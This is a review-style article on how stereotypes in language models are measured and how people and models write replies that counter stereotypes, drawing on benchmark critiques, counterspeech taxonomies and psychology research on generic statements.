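The argument works best when the two options are equally plausible and neither is an insult, which StereoSet doesn't guarantee. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of "The chef made ___ food", where the stereotypical word is "delicious" and the anti-stereotypical one is "disgusting". A good model should expect a chef's food to be delicious, yet the target is for it to have no preference. An even split may also be inaccurate where groups differ.

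Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) point out in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* that how often a model should prefer the anti-stereotypical sentence depends on what that sentence says. If a slur against women is paired with a neutral sentence like "all women are people", the model should prefer the neutral sentence every time, and 50% would be a terrible result. If the slur is paired with a slur against men, a model can reach 50% by preferring the misogynistic sentence half the time and the misandrist one the other half.

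The same problem affects the results from *AfriStereo*. Nine of the eleven models in its main test showed a significant preference for the stereotypes, giving them the higher probability in 63% to 78% of pairs. But one of those pairs is "old people are intelligent" against "old people are unintelligent", and a preference for the first counts as bias. The opposites formed by adding "not" may also skew the results, because the test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, and adding a word usually makes a sentence less probable, whatever group it is about.

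A test that forces a choice between a stereotype and its opposite also leaves out the option of not generalising. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) used BBQ, a set of questions where a model can answer that there isn't enough information. GPT-4o mini gave anti-stereotypical answers 27% of the time by default and 4% of the time when it reasoned step by step. On a test with two options, that drop would look like a move towards stereotypes, but here the model may have answered more often that there wasn't enough information.

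### Other problems with paired tests

Many of the test items are bad. *StereoSet* includes sentences like "Norway has a very cold climate", which isn't a stereotype about people. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a rival dataset, keeps the trait and changes the group ("women don't know how to drive" against "men don't know how to drive"). It reported that annotators validated 80% of its own items and 62% of StereoSet's. A stricter audit, which Pikuliak and colleagues cite, found problems in up to 94% of StereoSet items and accepted only 3% of CrowS-Pairs items. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned up both datasets before using them.

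Pikuliak and colleagues argue that improving StereoSet's items would not be enough, because the test has no control group. If a model finds "women are lazy" more probable than "women are diligent", it may also find "men are lazy" more probable than "men are diligent". They swapped the genders in StereoSet's gender items and retested RoBERTa-base. It preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original sentences and 64% of the swapped ones, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. In 39% of the items that had counted as showing a stereotype, the preference was stronger after the swap. Word frequency partly explains this, since the stereotypical words tended to be more common in English.

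The preference was still somewhat weaker for the swapped groups, so there was probably some real bias. Pikuliak and colleagues suggested measuring it by subtracting the control group's score from the original group's score, which requires four sentences instead of two.

Results also depend on the task's format. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.91 out of 1 when it made decisions about people and 0.16 when it answered questions about what was plausible. On fill-in-the-blank items, every model scored close to 1.

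### Two groups and two traits

In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (October 2026), Stepanova, Titov and colleagues returned to the four-sentence design and automated the writing of the opposites. They call the opposite of a stereotyped trait an "alternate attribute" and say that it need not work as a counter-stereotype. This distinction is useful because a word that works well in a test may not work well in a reply to a stereotype.

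Two open models wrote opposites for an initial set of 158 to 194 stereotypes in each of English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. The prompt required them to keep the group, the sentence structure and roughly the length. An affirmative sentence had to stay affirmative ("are lazy" becomes "are hardworking"), and a negated one had to stay negated ("do not understand technology" becomes "do not have any difficulty with technology"). This avoids simply adding "not", which Le Beux and colleagues sometimes did. The difference matters because language models often handle negation badly.

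A separate model then estimated the probability that each new sentence contradicted the original, and the reverse. A pair was kept only if both probabilities were above 0.8. Native speakers accepted between 92.5% and 97.5% of the kept pairs they checked, depending on the language. In each language, they also accepted at least eight of the ten pairs they saw that the filter had rejected, so the filter discards many good opposites.

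Many of the results would make poor replies, even though the models had done what the prompt asked. "Sleeping kids are cute" became "sleeping kids are hideous", and a claim that children from mainland China are "stupidly rich" became one that they are "incredibly poor".

Stepanova and colleagues use one example to show why a test needs the opposite of a stereotype. They measured the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each phrase after a mention of each group. The figures are average log-probabilities per token (a word or part of a word), and numbers closer to zero mean more probable.

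| | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 | 0.11 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 | −0.04 |

Testing only "good at math" would suggest that the model favours girls, because −2.82 is higher than −3.15, but testing only "bad at math" would suggest that it is biased against them. This happens because the model gives both phrases a higher probability after "girls". Comparing the values in the last column removes that general preference. The difference is 0.11 − (−0.04) = 0.15, which is positive, so the model links boys with being good at maths more than it does girls, the opposite of the first result.

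Across nine versions of open models and four languages, the models linked both a trait and its opposite to the same group for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes.

The subtraction is essentially the one that Pikuliak and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusted for the length of the phrases. Stepanova and colleagues add a second measure for comparing models and languages. For each group g, they turn the two log-probabilities, x for the stereotyped trait and y for its opposite, into the chance of seeing the stereotyped trait when those are the only two options:

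q_g = e^x / (e^x + e^y)

For boys this is about 0.53 and for girls about 0.49. With K groups, and p as the average of their q values, the measure is

I = (1/K) × Σ [ q_g log₂(q_g / p) + (1 − q_g) log₂((1 − q_g) / (1 − p)) ]

This is the mutual information between group and trait, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict which of the two traits comes next. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit. For boys, girls and maths it is about 0.001, and even a 55% to 45% split would give only 0.007, so the values are more useful for comparisons than on their own.

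Mutual information has no sign, so it gives the same value for a model that strongly links girls with being good at maths as for one that strongly links boys with it. Finding out whether a model leans towards a stereotype or against it requires the subtraction. Both measures also depend on wording. When Stepanova and colleagues split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half, the rankings had an average correlation between 0.6 and 0.7.

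## Kinds of counter-statement and how models write them

A reply can dispute "women are bad at science" by changing it to "women are gifted scientists", naming a good scientist, citing a statistic, pointing out that men can be bad at science too, asking what the speaker has seen, or making a joke. Researchers have sorted these replies in many ways, and *Echoes of Norms* (2026) notes that the lack of a common scheme makes their results hard to compare.

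Three papers from 2023 list kinds of reply specifically to stereotypes. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* lists five and *Beyond Denouncing Hate* lists six. Both base their lists on which parts of the implied statement a reply could change. Fraser, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes a Good Counter-Stereotype?*, list eleven, six from an earlier list of counterspeech types and five from other research. They left out hostile replies, which earlier work had found ineffective, and images. They also left out claims of affiliation with the speaker ("I'm a conservative too, but ..."), which they considered inappropriate for text written by AI.

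The three lists have 22 entries in total, which reduce to twelve kinds when overlapping entries are combined. In the table, G is the group, R the relation and Q the quality in the implied statement. A, M and F stand for the lists by Allaway et al., Mun et al. and Fraser et al. The replies in the last column are illustrations, not model outputs.

| Kind | Lists | Template | What it disputes | Reply to "women are bad at science" |
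|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-example | A, M, F | A member or subgroup of G + not R + Q | Everyone in G is Q | "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry." |
| Counter-fact | F | Evidence against the claim, often a statistic | Q is typical of G | "Women earn about half of US science and engineering bachelor's degrees." |
| Other qualities | M, F | G + R + a different quality | Q is what defines G | "Women are careful and inventive researchers." |
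| Broadening exception | A, M, F | Another group + R + Q | Q is special to G | "Men can be bad at science too." |
| Broadening universal | A, M, F | People in general + R + Q | Belonging to G is a good guide to Q | "Plenty of people are bad at science, whatever their gender." |
| External causes | M | Circumstances explain the link between G and Q | Q comes from G's nature | "Many universities kept women out for centuries, so most famous scientists were men." |
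| Denouncing | A, M, F | The remark is a stereotype, and it's wrong | The remark is acceptable | "That's a sexist stereotype, and it's wrong." |
| Warning of consequences | F | Repeating the remark hurts someone | The remark is harmless | "Girls who keep hearing this may give up on science." |
| Critical question | F | A question about the speaker's reasons | The speaker has good grounds | "How many women scientists have you worked with?" |
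| Perspective-taking | F | A request to imagine belonging to G | The remark is fair to people in G | "How would you feel if people assumed you couldn't do your job because of your sex?" |
| Empathy for the speaker | F | An acknowledgement of the speaker's view, then disagreement | Anyone who disagrees is an enemy | "I can see why it looks that way if all your science teachers were men, but it isn't true." |
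| Humour | F | A joke at the remark's expense | The remark deserves to be taken seriously | "Someone should have warned the Nobel committee before it gave Marie Curie two." |

The first six kinds dispute what the remark claims about the group. The other six question something else about the remark, such as whether the speaker has any evidence for it or whether people should say such things.

Some kinds of counter-statement cover quite different replies in different studies. For "other qualities", Mun and colleagues require a quality that bears on the stereotype, so "women are profound" can answer "women are shallow" but "women are fun" cannot. Fraser's team asked only for positive characteristics of the group. In response to "Muslim women wear hijab", ChatGPT listed strengths such as education and resilience, which are unrelated to wearing hijab. Allaway's version of denouncing is the fixed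 sentence "All groups of people deserve tolerance", which doesn't identify the remark as a stereotype.

### Exceptions and comparisons

Counter-examples and broadening replies are both useful because a generic can suggest two things at once. In Allaway and colleagues' example, "Scots are drunkards" suggests that all Scots are disposed to drink too much, and that they do so more than other people, such as the English. Naming a sober Scot answers only the first suggestion, and saying that the English can also be drunkards answers only the second.

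Broadening also challenges the stereotype's usefulness as a shortcut for guessing what a stranger is like. If vanity is common in everyone, the stereotype that women are vain doesn't help much in guessing whether a particular woman or man is vain.

These replies are weak because it takes so little to make them true. "Men can be bad at science too" is true if two men are bad at science, so the speaker can agree and still think that women are worse on average. Disputing that would require a counter-fact that compares the sexes. The sample counter-fact in the table is a share of degrees, which shows who studies science but is only indirect evidence of who is good at it.

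Most of the first six kinds work poorly against rules, as with "boys don't cry". When Fraser's team asked for counter-facts about "men should never cry", ChatGPT produced the statistic that men cry between 6 and 17 times a year on average. A critical question suits a rule better. For "women should be nice", ChatGPT generated the question of why women should put being nice ahead of standing up for what they believe in, which the speaker can't answer with a statistic.

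### Why people discount counter-examples

Someone who thinks lawyers are outgoing and then meets an introverted one can decide that she is an unusual kind of lawyer and go on believing that lawyers in general are outgoing. Psychologists call this subtyping.

Kunda and Oleson (1995), in *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, studied when people keep a stereotype after reading about someone who doesn't fit it. Some participants were also told a neutral fact about the person, unrelated to the stereotype. Participants who weren't told this fact changed their stereotypes, but those who were told it did not, and they came to see the fact as a mark of an unusual member of the group. The fact didn't have this effect when the person fitted the stereotype to an extreme degree. Kunda and Oleson concluded that people were using the fact to explain away someone who challenged their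 belief.

Allaway and colleagues cite this study as a reason to expect little from counter-examples, but it also found that a counter-example changed people's minds when it included nothing they could use to treat the person as an exception.

That condition is hard for a reply to meet. Famous people come with plenty of extra facts, and a reader can easily decide that Marie Curie's example reveals little about women today because she was a genius or was born in another century. Subgroups may be even worse, because a subgroup is already a separate category. A reader who sees "Women physicists aren't bad at science" can easily treat women physicists as the exceptions. A woman with no distinguishing features would fit the experiment better, but forum readers would have little reason to believe she exists.

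Fraser's team describe an experiment that may show the same process. People who had seen pictures of admired Black people and despised white people showed less racial bias on the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task, but their stated attitudes didn't change, possibly because they treated the admired people as exceptions.

### What an external cause can loosen

Replies that cite external causes are based on a different line of research. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, in *Structural thinking about social categories*, point out that someone who says "immigrants hold poorly paid jobs" could think immigrants are lazy or that they face unfair barriers. They call the barrier explanation structural because it attributes the trait to the group's position in society.

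In the first experiment, 77 people read 18 facts about the Borunians, an invented immigrant group in the invented country of Kemi. All the facts were worded as generics. Six came with an explanation based on Borunian identity (for example, they wear a special tattoo because their traditions matter to them). Six came with a structural explanation (for example, they hold poorly paid jobs because the law favours Kemi citizens for better ones). The other six were incidental, such as a habit of having barbecues all year round. A separate group of people had judged the three sets of facts to be about equally common among Borunians.

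Participants rated how well each feature fit a definition of a Borunian, whether a Borunian without it would still really be a Borunian, or whether "because he is a Borunian" was a good explanation of it. Features with structural explanations fit the definition less well than features tied to identity, and people thought a Borunian could more easily lose them and still be a Borunian. However, "because he is a Borunian" seemed an equally good explanation for both kinds of feature. Structural explanations therefore made features seem less essential to the group, but people still accepted group membership as an explanation for them.

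A tattoo may simply define a group better than a low-paid job does, however each is explained. A second experiment, with 47 people, avoided this problem by giving different explanations for the same trait. For poorly paid jobs, some people read that Borunians were reluctant to take on demanding work, and others that employers had to file complicated paperwork to hire them. Participants then rated how plausible they found possible meanings of the generic. Averaged over all conditions, "by virtue of being Borunians" scored higher than "by virtue of their position in Kemi society" (5.17 against 4.40 out of 7). This suggests that people tend to look for the cause inside the group, which makes it harder to persuade them with a reply that cites external causes.

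Mun and colleagues cite this research in support of external causes. Their sample reply tells someone who thinks women are shallow that sexism and inequality have "perpetuated this false stereotype". The reply explains why people hold the belief and denies that women have the trait. In the experiments, by contrast, the Borunians really did hold poorly paid jobs, and the structural explanation accounted for that. The experiments therefore don't show whether explaining the origin of a false belief makes readers less essentialist.

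A structural explanation suits a real difference, such as women's lower average pay. But if a model replied to "women are bad at science" by saying that schools have held women back, it would concede that women are bad at science and dispute only the reason.

### Filling in templates

Allaway and colleagues built their replies with a program that used a language model for only one step. For "women are bad at science", it would work like this:

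1. Split the statement into "women", "are" and "bad at science".
2. Ask GPT-3, a model from 2020, for women and for subgroups of women. The prompt contained a list of five examples for men, followed by the start of the same kind of list for women.
3. Turn each answer into an exception, such as "businesswomen are not bad at science". A truth discriminator, which is a separate model trained to estimate whether such statements are true and relevant, then ranks the exceptions. Combine the top three individuals into one reply and the top three subgroups into another.
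4. For the broadening exception, replace "women" with the group that people see as oppressing them, which is men. For the broadening universal, replace "women" with "lots of people".
5. Hedge the verb in both broadening replies, so that "are" becomes "can also be" or "can be". "Should" becomes "should also", and most other verbs get "may also".
6. Start every reply with "Actually, this is a generalization about women".

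The hedge keeps the program from answering one stereotype with another. Without it, the reply to "women are vain" would be "men are vain".

The templates guarantee the requested kind of reply, but not that its content makes sense. When prompted for Ethiopians who are not dirty, the program generated "kenyan marathon runners, michael jackson, and ryan reynolds", none of whom are Ethiopian. When prompted for individual Muslims who are not terrorists, it listed two groups, adult Muslim men and all Muslims, along with Malala Yousafzai. Some other answers were opinions, such as the claim that Taylor Swift, Sarah Palin and Scarlett Johansson are not vain.

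The prompt probably caused some of these errors. Ryan Reynolds was one of the five men in the example list, so GPT-3 may have copied his name. Barack Obama and Usain Bolt were also on that list, and both appeared in a reply about Black people who work, where they happened to fit. The prompt for individuals introduced its examples as "groups of men", which may explain why GPT-3 sometimes answered with groups.

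The truth discriminator didn't remove these answers. It may have checked the wrong thing, since "Ryan Reynolds is not dirty" is an acceptable statement and the mistake is calling him Ethiopian. Ranking also has a built-in weakness, because three answers always come top even when all of them are bad.

The broadening replies had fewer factual problems, and annotators marked only 7% of the broadening exceptions as incorrect. But a correct reply can still be a bad one. In response to the stereotype that women are sex objects, the program wrote "Men can also be sex objects" and "Lots of people can be sex objects". These replies imply that the description doesn't apply especially to women, but also that it is a reasonable way to describe people. A broadening reply works best when the quality is an ordinary failing, like being bad at science or driving badly, because a reply that broadens an insult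 insults more people.

Choosing the other group raises a similar problem. "Men" is an obvious counterpart to "women", but many groups have no single counterpart, and a careless choice could attach the stereotype to another minority. Allaway and colleagues list this among the risks of their method.

### Asking a chatbot for one kind of reply

Fraser's team did not use the pipeline. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) a stereotype, told it which kind of reply to use, and asked for one sentence in the style of a tweet. They set the one-sentence limit because ChatGPT otherwise wrote a paragraph that mixed several kinds. They tried each of 18 stereotypes with all eleven kinds, for a total of 198 prompts.

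Two of ChatGPT's responses to "women are natural caretakers" show how counter-statements can fail. When prompted for counter-examples with "examples of real people", it chose the primatologist Jane Goodall, who "devoted her life to studying and protecting chimpanzees". Protecting chimpanzees is itself a kind of caretaking, so she is a poor counter-example. When prompted for humour, it granted that women may be natural caretakers and then added, "have you seen us try to assemble IKEA furniture?", with a hashtag recommending that they call "the guy". This response left the original stereotype unchallenged and added another, that women need a man to assemble furniture.

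ChatGPT also speaks as a woman in the joke. In another, it speaks as a Native American with "a healthy appreciation for fermented berries". Fraser and her colleagues had excluded affiliation for this sort of reason, and concluded that ChatGPT shouldn't claim to belong to any human group. They found more than a third of its jokes potentially offensive, but none of its other replies. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, also reports that models struggle with humorous counterspeech, though the comparison it cites used models from the same period or older.

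ChatGPT rarely offered empathy alone. It would express understanding for the speaker and then add another kind of reply, usually a general statement that gender doesn't determine the trait. This is probably unavoidable, because sympathy alone wouldn't counter the stereotype.

A prompt can also include rules like those Allaway's program applied in code. Stepanova and colleagues used such a prompt to write opposites. They mainly used Gemma-4-31B, an open model that followed the instructions well, and used Qwen3 where Gemma failed.

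### How often ChatGPT missed the requested kind

Fraser and three colleagues checked whether each of the 198 replies was the kind of counter-statement they had asked for. Most were, but ChatGPT got broadening exceptions wrong more than 70% of the time. When asked to name other groups with the trait, it usually wrote that anyone can have it. For "rich people are greedy", it wrote that greed isn't exclusive to the rich and that people of any economic status can be selfish, which is a broadening universal.

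The problem recurred in a larger set of replies. In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts with ten negative stereotypes about women, including "women are bad at science", and ten about men. They rejected 31 of the 220 replies for being the wrong kind or not countering the stereotype. These included 16 of the 20 attempts at broadening exceptions, compared with 15 of the 200 replies for the other ten kinds. Of those 15, four were for empathy, three were for counter-facts, and no other kind had more than two.

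The two papers explain the failures differently. Fraser and her colleagues suggest that suitable examples are hard to find, since the model would have to think of someone known for being both greedy and poor. That can't fully explain the failures on gender stereotypes, where the obvious answer is the other gender, which Allaway's program could produce by simple substitution. Nejadgholi and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT was avoiding negative statements about social groups. This fits "rich people are greedy" better than "women are natural caretakers", because saying that men can be natural caretakers wouldn't insult anyone. ChatGPT still answered the caretaker stereotype with a statement about nurturing people "regardless of gender".

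The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. Fraser's team asked ChatGPT to broaden the statement to include "other groups that have this trait" for broadening exceptions, and "all people that have this trait" for broadening universals. Neither prompt explained the difference or gave an example, and someone who saw only one of them might easily write the other kind. The team tried several wordings on a small set of stereotypes before choosing these, but a prompt with the wording "name one other group" would have been a fairer test of whether ChatGPT could write broadening exceptions.

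A reply could pass the crowd workers' check and still be a poor example of its kind. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* used five stereotypes about women from Nejadgholi's set, chosen because crowd workers had found the replies to them plausible and inoffensive, and showed readers lightly edited versions of those replies. One stereotype was "women are just bad at science". The counter-fact was clear enough, giving women's share of science degrees and of jobs in the life sciences. The broadening universal urged people to stop spreading the stereotype that "all individuals who struggle with science are inherently bad at it", which nobody had mentioned. The sentence contains "regardless of gender", so it looks like a broadening universal, but it never says that people of any gender can be bad at science.

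If a broadening universal does badly in an experiment that compares kinds of reply, the reason could be either the idea behind it or garbled wording.

These figures are for GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Current models follow short instructions much more reliably and would probably name another group when asked. It is less certain that they would choose a sensible group or write a joke worth posting.

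### What models write when nobody specifies a kind

A moderator who pastes a remark into a chatbot is unlikely to ask for a broadening exception. Mun and colleagues tested a plain request for help responding to a harmful post. They used GPT-4 and Alpaca, a small open model from 2023, and compared the output with two collections of human-written replies.

One collection came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment changes someone's view, that person can award it a delta. The collection had 5,191 comments, with and without deltas, on 1,586 posts that Mun and colleagues had identified as harmful to a group. GPT-4 labelled which of the six kinds each comment contained, and a comment could contain several.

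| Share of replies containing | Human comments with a delta | GPT-4 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 32.6% | 55.6% | 32.3% |
| Counter-examples | 43.6% | 31.5% | 11.4% |

Mun and colleagues conclude that machines tend towards general replies such as denouncing, while people use more specific ones such as counter-examples. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 denounced more often than the successful human commenters, but Alpaca denounced about as often as they did. Both models used counter-examples less often than those commenters.

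GPT-4 also used more kinds of counter-statement per reply, averaging 4.05, compared with 3.56 for the human comments and 2.30 for Alpaca. It therefore mostly added its extra denunciations to other arguments.

The other collection, Multitarget-CONAN, contains short replies to hate speech, written jointly by people and a model and edited by staff of non-governmental organisations. Denouncing appeared in 48.3% of these replies and counter-examples in 12.6%. When the models replied to the same hateful posts, the rate of denouncing reached 96.9%. People also denounce more when the post is hateful and nobody has invited a debate, so part of the apparent difference between people and machines depends on the setting.

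The labels further weaken the evidence about denouncing, so the shortage of counter-examples is the better-supported finding. Mun and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against 200 replies they had labelled themselves. For counter-examples, GPT-4 scored 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with the 0.42 it would have scored by never applying the label. For denouncing, it scored 0.46, compared with 0.44. Random errors would tend to shrink a gap between two sets of replies, but GPT-4 may have systematically labelled its own polite disapproval as denouncing, which could have widened the gap.

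One example suggests a reason for that shortage. A Reddit user claimed that gay men are incapable of committed relationships. One commenter replied that both of his close gay friends were in long-term monogamous relationships. Another said that he was gay and had been with his partner for 17 years. GPT-4 wrote that gay people's choices are as diverse as anyone's, objected that the user had no data for a figure of 98%, and called for understanding and acceptance.

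The human replies are more concrete, and Mun and colleagues noticed that many human counter-examples come from personal experience. A model has no gay friends or partner of 17 years, so it can't honestly reply this way. It could cite well-known couples or survey data instead, but the couples are easier to dismiss as special cases and the data is harder to get right. Mun and colleagues suggest that models may have seen too few examples that go against stereotypes, but their lack of personal experience could be just as important.

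More recent evidence shows a smaller difference in denouncing. For *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 853 offensive Twitter comments on news stories, each with a human reply. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3 model write replies without further instructions. The table shows how the replies split among some of the nine types they used.

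| Type of reply | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Presenting facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Counter-questions | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |

These percentages are shares of a total, so they aren't comparable with Mun's, which count every reply that contains a given kind. The comments were also offensive remarks in general, not all of which expressed stereotypes. Even so, the models were only slightly more likely than people to denounce. They differed more in manner, as they were more polite and less likely to joke or ask questions. The labels are again uncertain, since human annotators agreed only moderately on each reply's type (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

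The models' replies were also much less varied than the human ones. Lin and colleagues increased the variety by naming a type of counter-statement and including a few examples in the prompt, and by supplying the news story's headline. A moderator who often answers the same stereotype would have a practical reason to do the same.

The belief that uninstructed models simply denounce stereotypes persists, although it is based on older models. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* repeated it in 2025, citing Mun's experiment. One reply from the 2026 experiment by Damo and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. Given only the message, Ministral answered the complaint about work discrimination with specific arguments instead of simply denouncing the message.

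Some recent work leaves the final wording to professionals. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), a model used three strategies to write replies to claims that were both hateful and false. Twenty-three fact-checkers and NGO staff from seven organisations in four countries then revised the replies, checking whether each one followed the guidelines for its strategy, gave enough information and sounded natural. The revised versions did better in both human and automatic evaluations.

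## Wording a reply so that it does not reinforce the stereotype

The reply "Girls are good at maths too" shares a problem with the claim that girls can't do maths, even though it looks like a safe answer. Both are generics that treat girls as a kind of person whose mathematical ability can be summed up in general terms. The word "too" may add another problem, because it suggests that others, presumably boys, were already good at maths.

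Rhodes and colleagues argue that a child who hears the generic statement "boys play baseball" learns about the speaker as well as about baseball. The speaker could have said "kids play baseball" or "this boy plays baseball" but chose to talk about boys, so the child infers that the speaker sees boys as a real and important category. A generic denial, such as "boys don't play baseball," disputes the trait but doesn't counter that inference.

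### Correcting the form instead of the content

Researchers have tested this idea by letting children overhear disagreements. In one experiment that Rhodes and colleagues describe, a speaker said of the invented people from the earlier experiments, "Zarpies have striped hair." Some children then heard a second speaker answer, "No they don't!", while others heard, "No, this Zarpie has striped hair." The children who heard the flat denial developed more essentialist beliefs about Zarpies, even though the two speakers had not agreed on any fact about what Zarpies are like.

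*Form Over Content*, a 2019 conference summary that seems to cover part of the same research, adds a test with a real group. Children heard that "girls have flurp hair", and a second speaker either agreed or said, "No, THIS girl has flurp hair." Children who heard the correction had weaker essentialist beliefs about gender than those who heard agreement. The test didn't include an ordinary denial, so it doesn't show that narrowing the claim to one girl works better than simply denying it.

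*Speaking of Kinds* (Foster-Hanson, Leslie and Rhodes, 2022), the published version, reports two preregistered studies with 497 children aged four to seven. Its conclusions are more cautious than those in the conference summary. Narrowing a generic claim to one individual made children less likely to think that the group explains what its members are like. Only broadening the claim to a wider category, such as from girls to children, reduced support for gender norms. Neither correction changed beliefs about whether the traits were inherited, and there were mixed effects on how far children generalised from one member to others.

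The two corrections therefore suit different remarks. Broadening looks like the better choice for a gender norm such as "boys don't cry", as in "Everyone cries sometimes." Narrowing suits a generalization from one case. If someone complains about a lab partner and concludes that women are bad at science, a reply could be "It sounds as if your lab partner was bad at science." Many forum posts don't mention an individual to narrow the claim to, although the reply could ask whom the speaker had in mind. Neither correction affected beliefs about inheritance, so a reply to "women are born that way" needs an argument as well as careful wording.

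Adults respond to the same difference in wording. In *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements* (2025), Zhang, Leslie and colleagues gave each of 284 American adults 16 generics about Zarpies, 16 sentences about individual Zarpies, or nothing. Participants then imagined a Zarpie with a new habit, such as painting their hands yellow, and estimated what percentage of Zarpies did the same. Compared with people who had heard nothing, those who heard generics gave higher estimates and those who heard about individuals gave lower ones, so the sentences about individuals made people less willing to generalise about the group.

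Zhang's team explain this with a model of a listener who is estimating θ, the probability that any given trait is one the group tends to share. In the simplest version, the listener starts with no idea what θ is and takes every generic at face value. After n generics about different traits, the estimate is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The listener's estimate of θ starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 after one generic, and reaches 0.94 after 16. A sentence about one Zarpie, taken literally, gives the listener no information about θ. The estimate falls only if the listener also reasons that the speaker would have used a generic if one had been appropriate. Readers already have firm ideas about women, so a single sentence in a forum reply should change their views much less than it changes those of someone who has never heard of Zarpies.

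The effect of generics also depends on how knowledgeable the speaker seems. In *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs* (2025), Stephenson, Moran and colleagues tested 448 children and 433 adults. The narrator claimed either to know the Zarpies' town well or never to have been there. When the narrator seemed knowledgeable, generics roughly doubled the odds of an essentialist answer from adults in one study and tripled them in the other. When the narrator seemed ignorant, generics had no detectable effect on adults. Children ignored the narrator's knowledge when the questions came at the end, but took it into account when they answered after each sentence. A moderator or chatbot that readers regard as well informed may therefore need to be more careful with generics than an anonymous commenter.

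### Well-meant generics at home

Parents often use generics to oppose stereotypes. For *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes recorded 192 parents talking about a picture book with their three- to five-year-old children, and tested the children's beliefs about gender. Parents who used proportionally more generics when talking about gender tended to have children with more essentialist beliefs about it.

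As mentioned earlier, even counter-stereotypical generics predicted essentialism (p = 0.005 in the study's supplement). Stereotypical and neutral generics predicted stereotyping, but the association for counter-stereotypical ones could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Both results for counter-stereotypical generics rest on few sentences, because parents averaged only about one per conversation, compared with six or seven neutral generics like "moms eat breakfast".

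More than half of the counter-stereotypical generics contained a hedge, as in "girls can play football" or "dads sometimes take care of babies". The researchers did not test hedged sentences separately, but the result gives little reason to think that hedging solves the problem. Allaway's program also generated a hedged sentence, which said that men "can also be" vain.

A correlation like this can't show that the parents' sentences caused the children's beliefs. A parent may say "girls can play with trucks too" because the child has just announced that trucks are for boys, in which case the belief came first. Parents who see gender as a deep division may also use more generics and pass on their views in other ways, such as through the toys they buy.

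The benefit may come mainly from talking about individuals rather than from avoiding generics. The main analysis measured generics as a share of all talk about gender, and that share rises when a parent uses fewer phrases like "that girl". When the researchers counted sentences instead, the total number of generics did not predict essentialism, but more mentions of specific girls and boys went with less of it. The count of counter-stereotypical generics still predicted essentialism (p = 0.037), so talking about individuals doesn't explain everything. Either way, the advice from Benitez and her co-authors is reasonable. For a small child, "That girl is great at soccer!" is probably better than "Girls are good at soccer too!"

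### Whether the content can make up for the form

In the striped-hair experiment described earlier, Benitez, Leshin and Rhodes (2022), in *The influence of linguistic form and causal explanations*, randomly assigned both the wording and the cause so that they could separate their effects. Generics made the 199 children more essentialist whether the cause they heard was biological or cultural, but both the wording and the cause influenced the 234 adults. A generic that explains a difference by upbringing can therefore make a six-year-old more essentialist, even if an adult would take the explanation into account.

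Some researchers doubt that generics convey essences even to children. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (2020) concludes that children can see a group as a kind without giving it an essence. Children aged four to nine heard biological or cultural generics about a new group. They then accepted explanations that appealed to group membership 87% of the time, with similar rates after cultural generics (84%) and biological ones (91%). Rhodes and colleagues object to drawing negative conclusions from a single measure, since essentialism has several strands. But their own position is similar, because they suspect that generics promote the idea of a natural kind more consistently than the idea of a hidden cause.

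Counter-stereotypical generics, such as "boys play with dolls too", also have defenders. Rhodes and colleagues cite Saul's *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* as one defence. A boy who has heard that dolls are for girls may need to be told that boys in general are allowed to play with them, and a story about one boy might not reassure him. The experiments on Zarpies can't measure this benefit, because there was no existing rule about what Zarpies are allowed to do.

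### "As good as boys"

"Girls are as good as boys at maths" has a further problem because English speakers tend to put the standard at the end of a comparison. For example, they say that zebras are like horses more readily than that horses are like zebras. Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, predicted that readers would therefore see boys as the standard for maths and infer that boys have more natural talent.

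In the first experiment, 640 American adults either read nothing or read a short summary of real research that had found no gender difference in maths. The summary stated the equality three times, and only the wording of those statements varied. Participants then said which gender was naturally more skilled, or which had to work harder to be good, in which case the researchers counted the other gender as more talented. A second experiment, also with 640 adults, did the same for verbal ability, where the stereotype favours girls.

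| Wording of the summary | Favoured boys at maths | Favoured girls at verbal ability |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls are as good as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys are as good as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys are equally good | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls are equally good | 53% | 70% |

People who read that girls do as well as boys at maths were not measurably less likely to favour boys than people who had read nothing. Among those who read that boys do as well as girls, about two thirds favoured girls. Making both genders the subject of the sentence worked best for maths, and their order made no significant difference.

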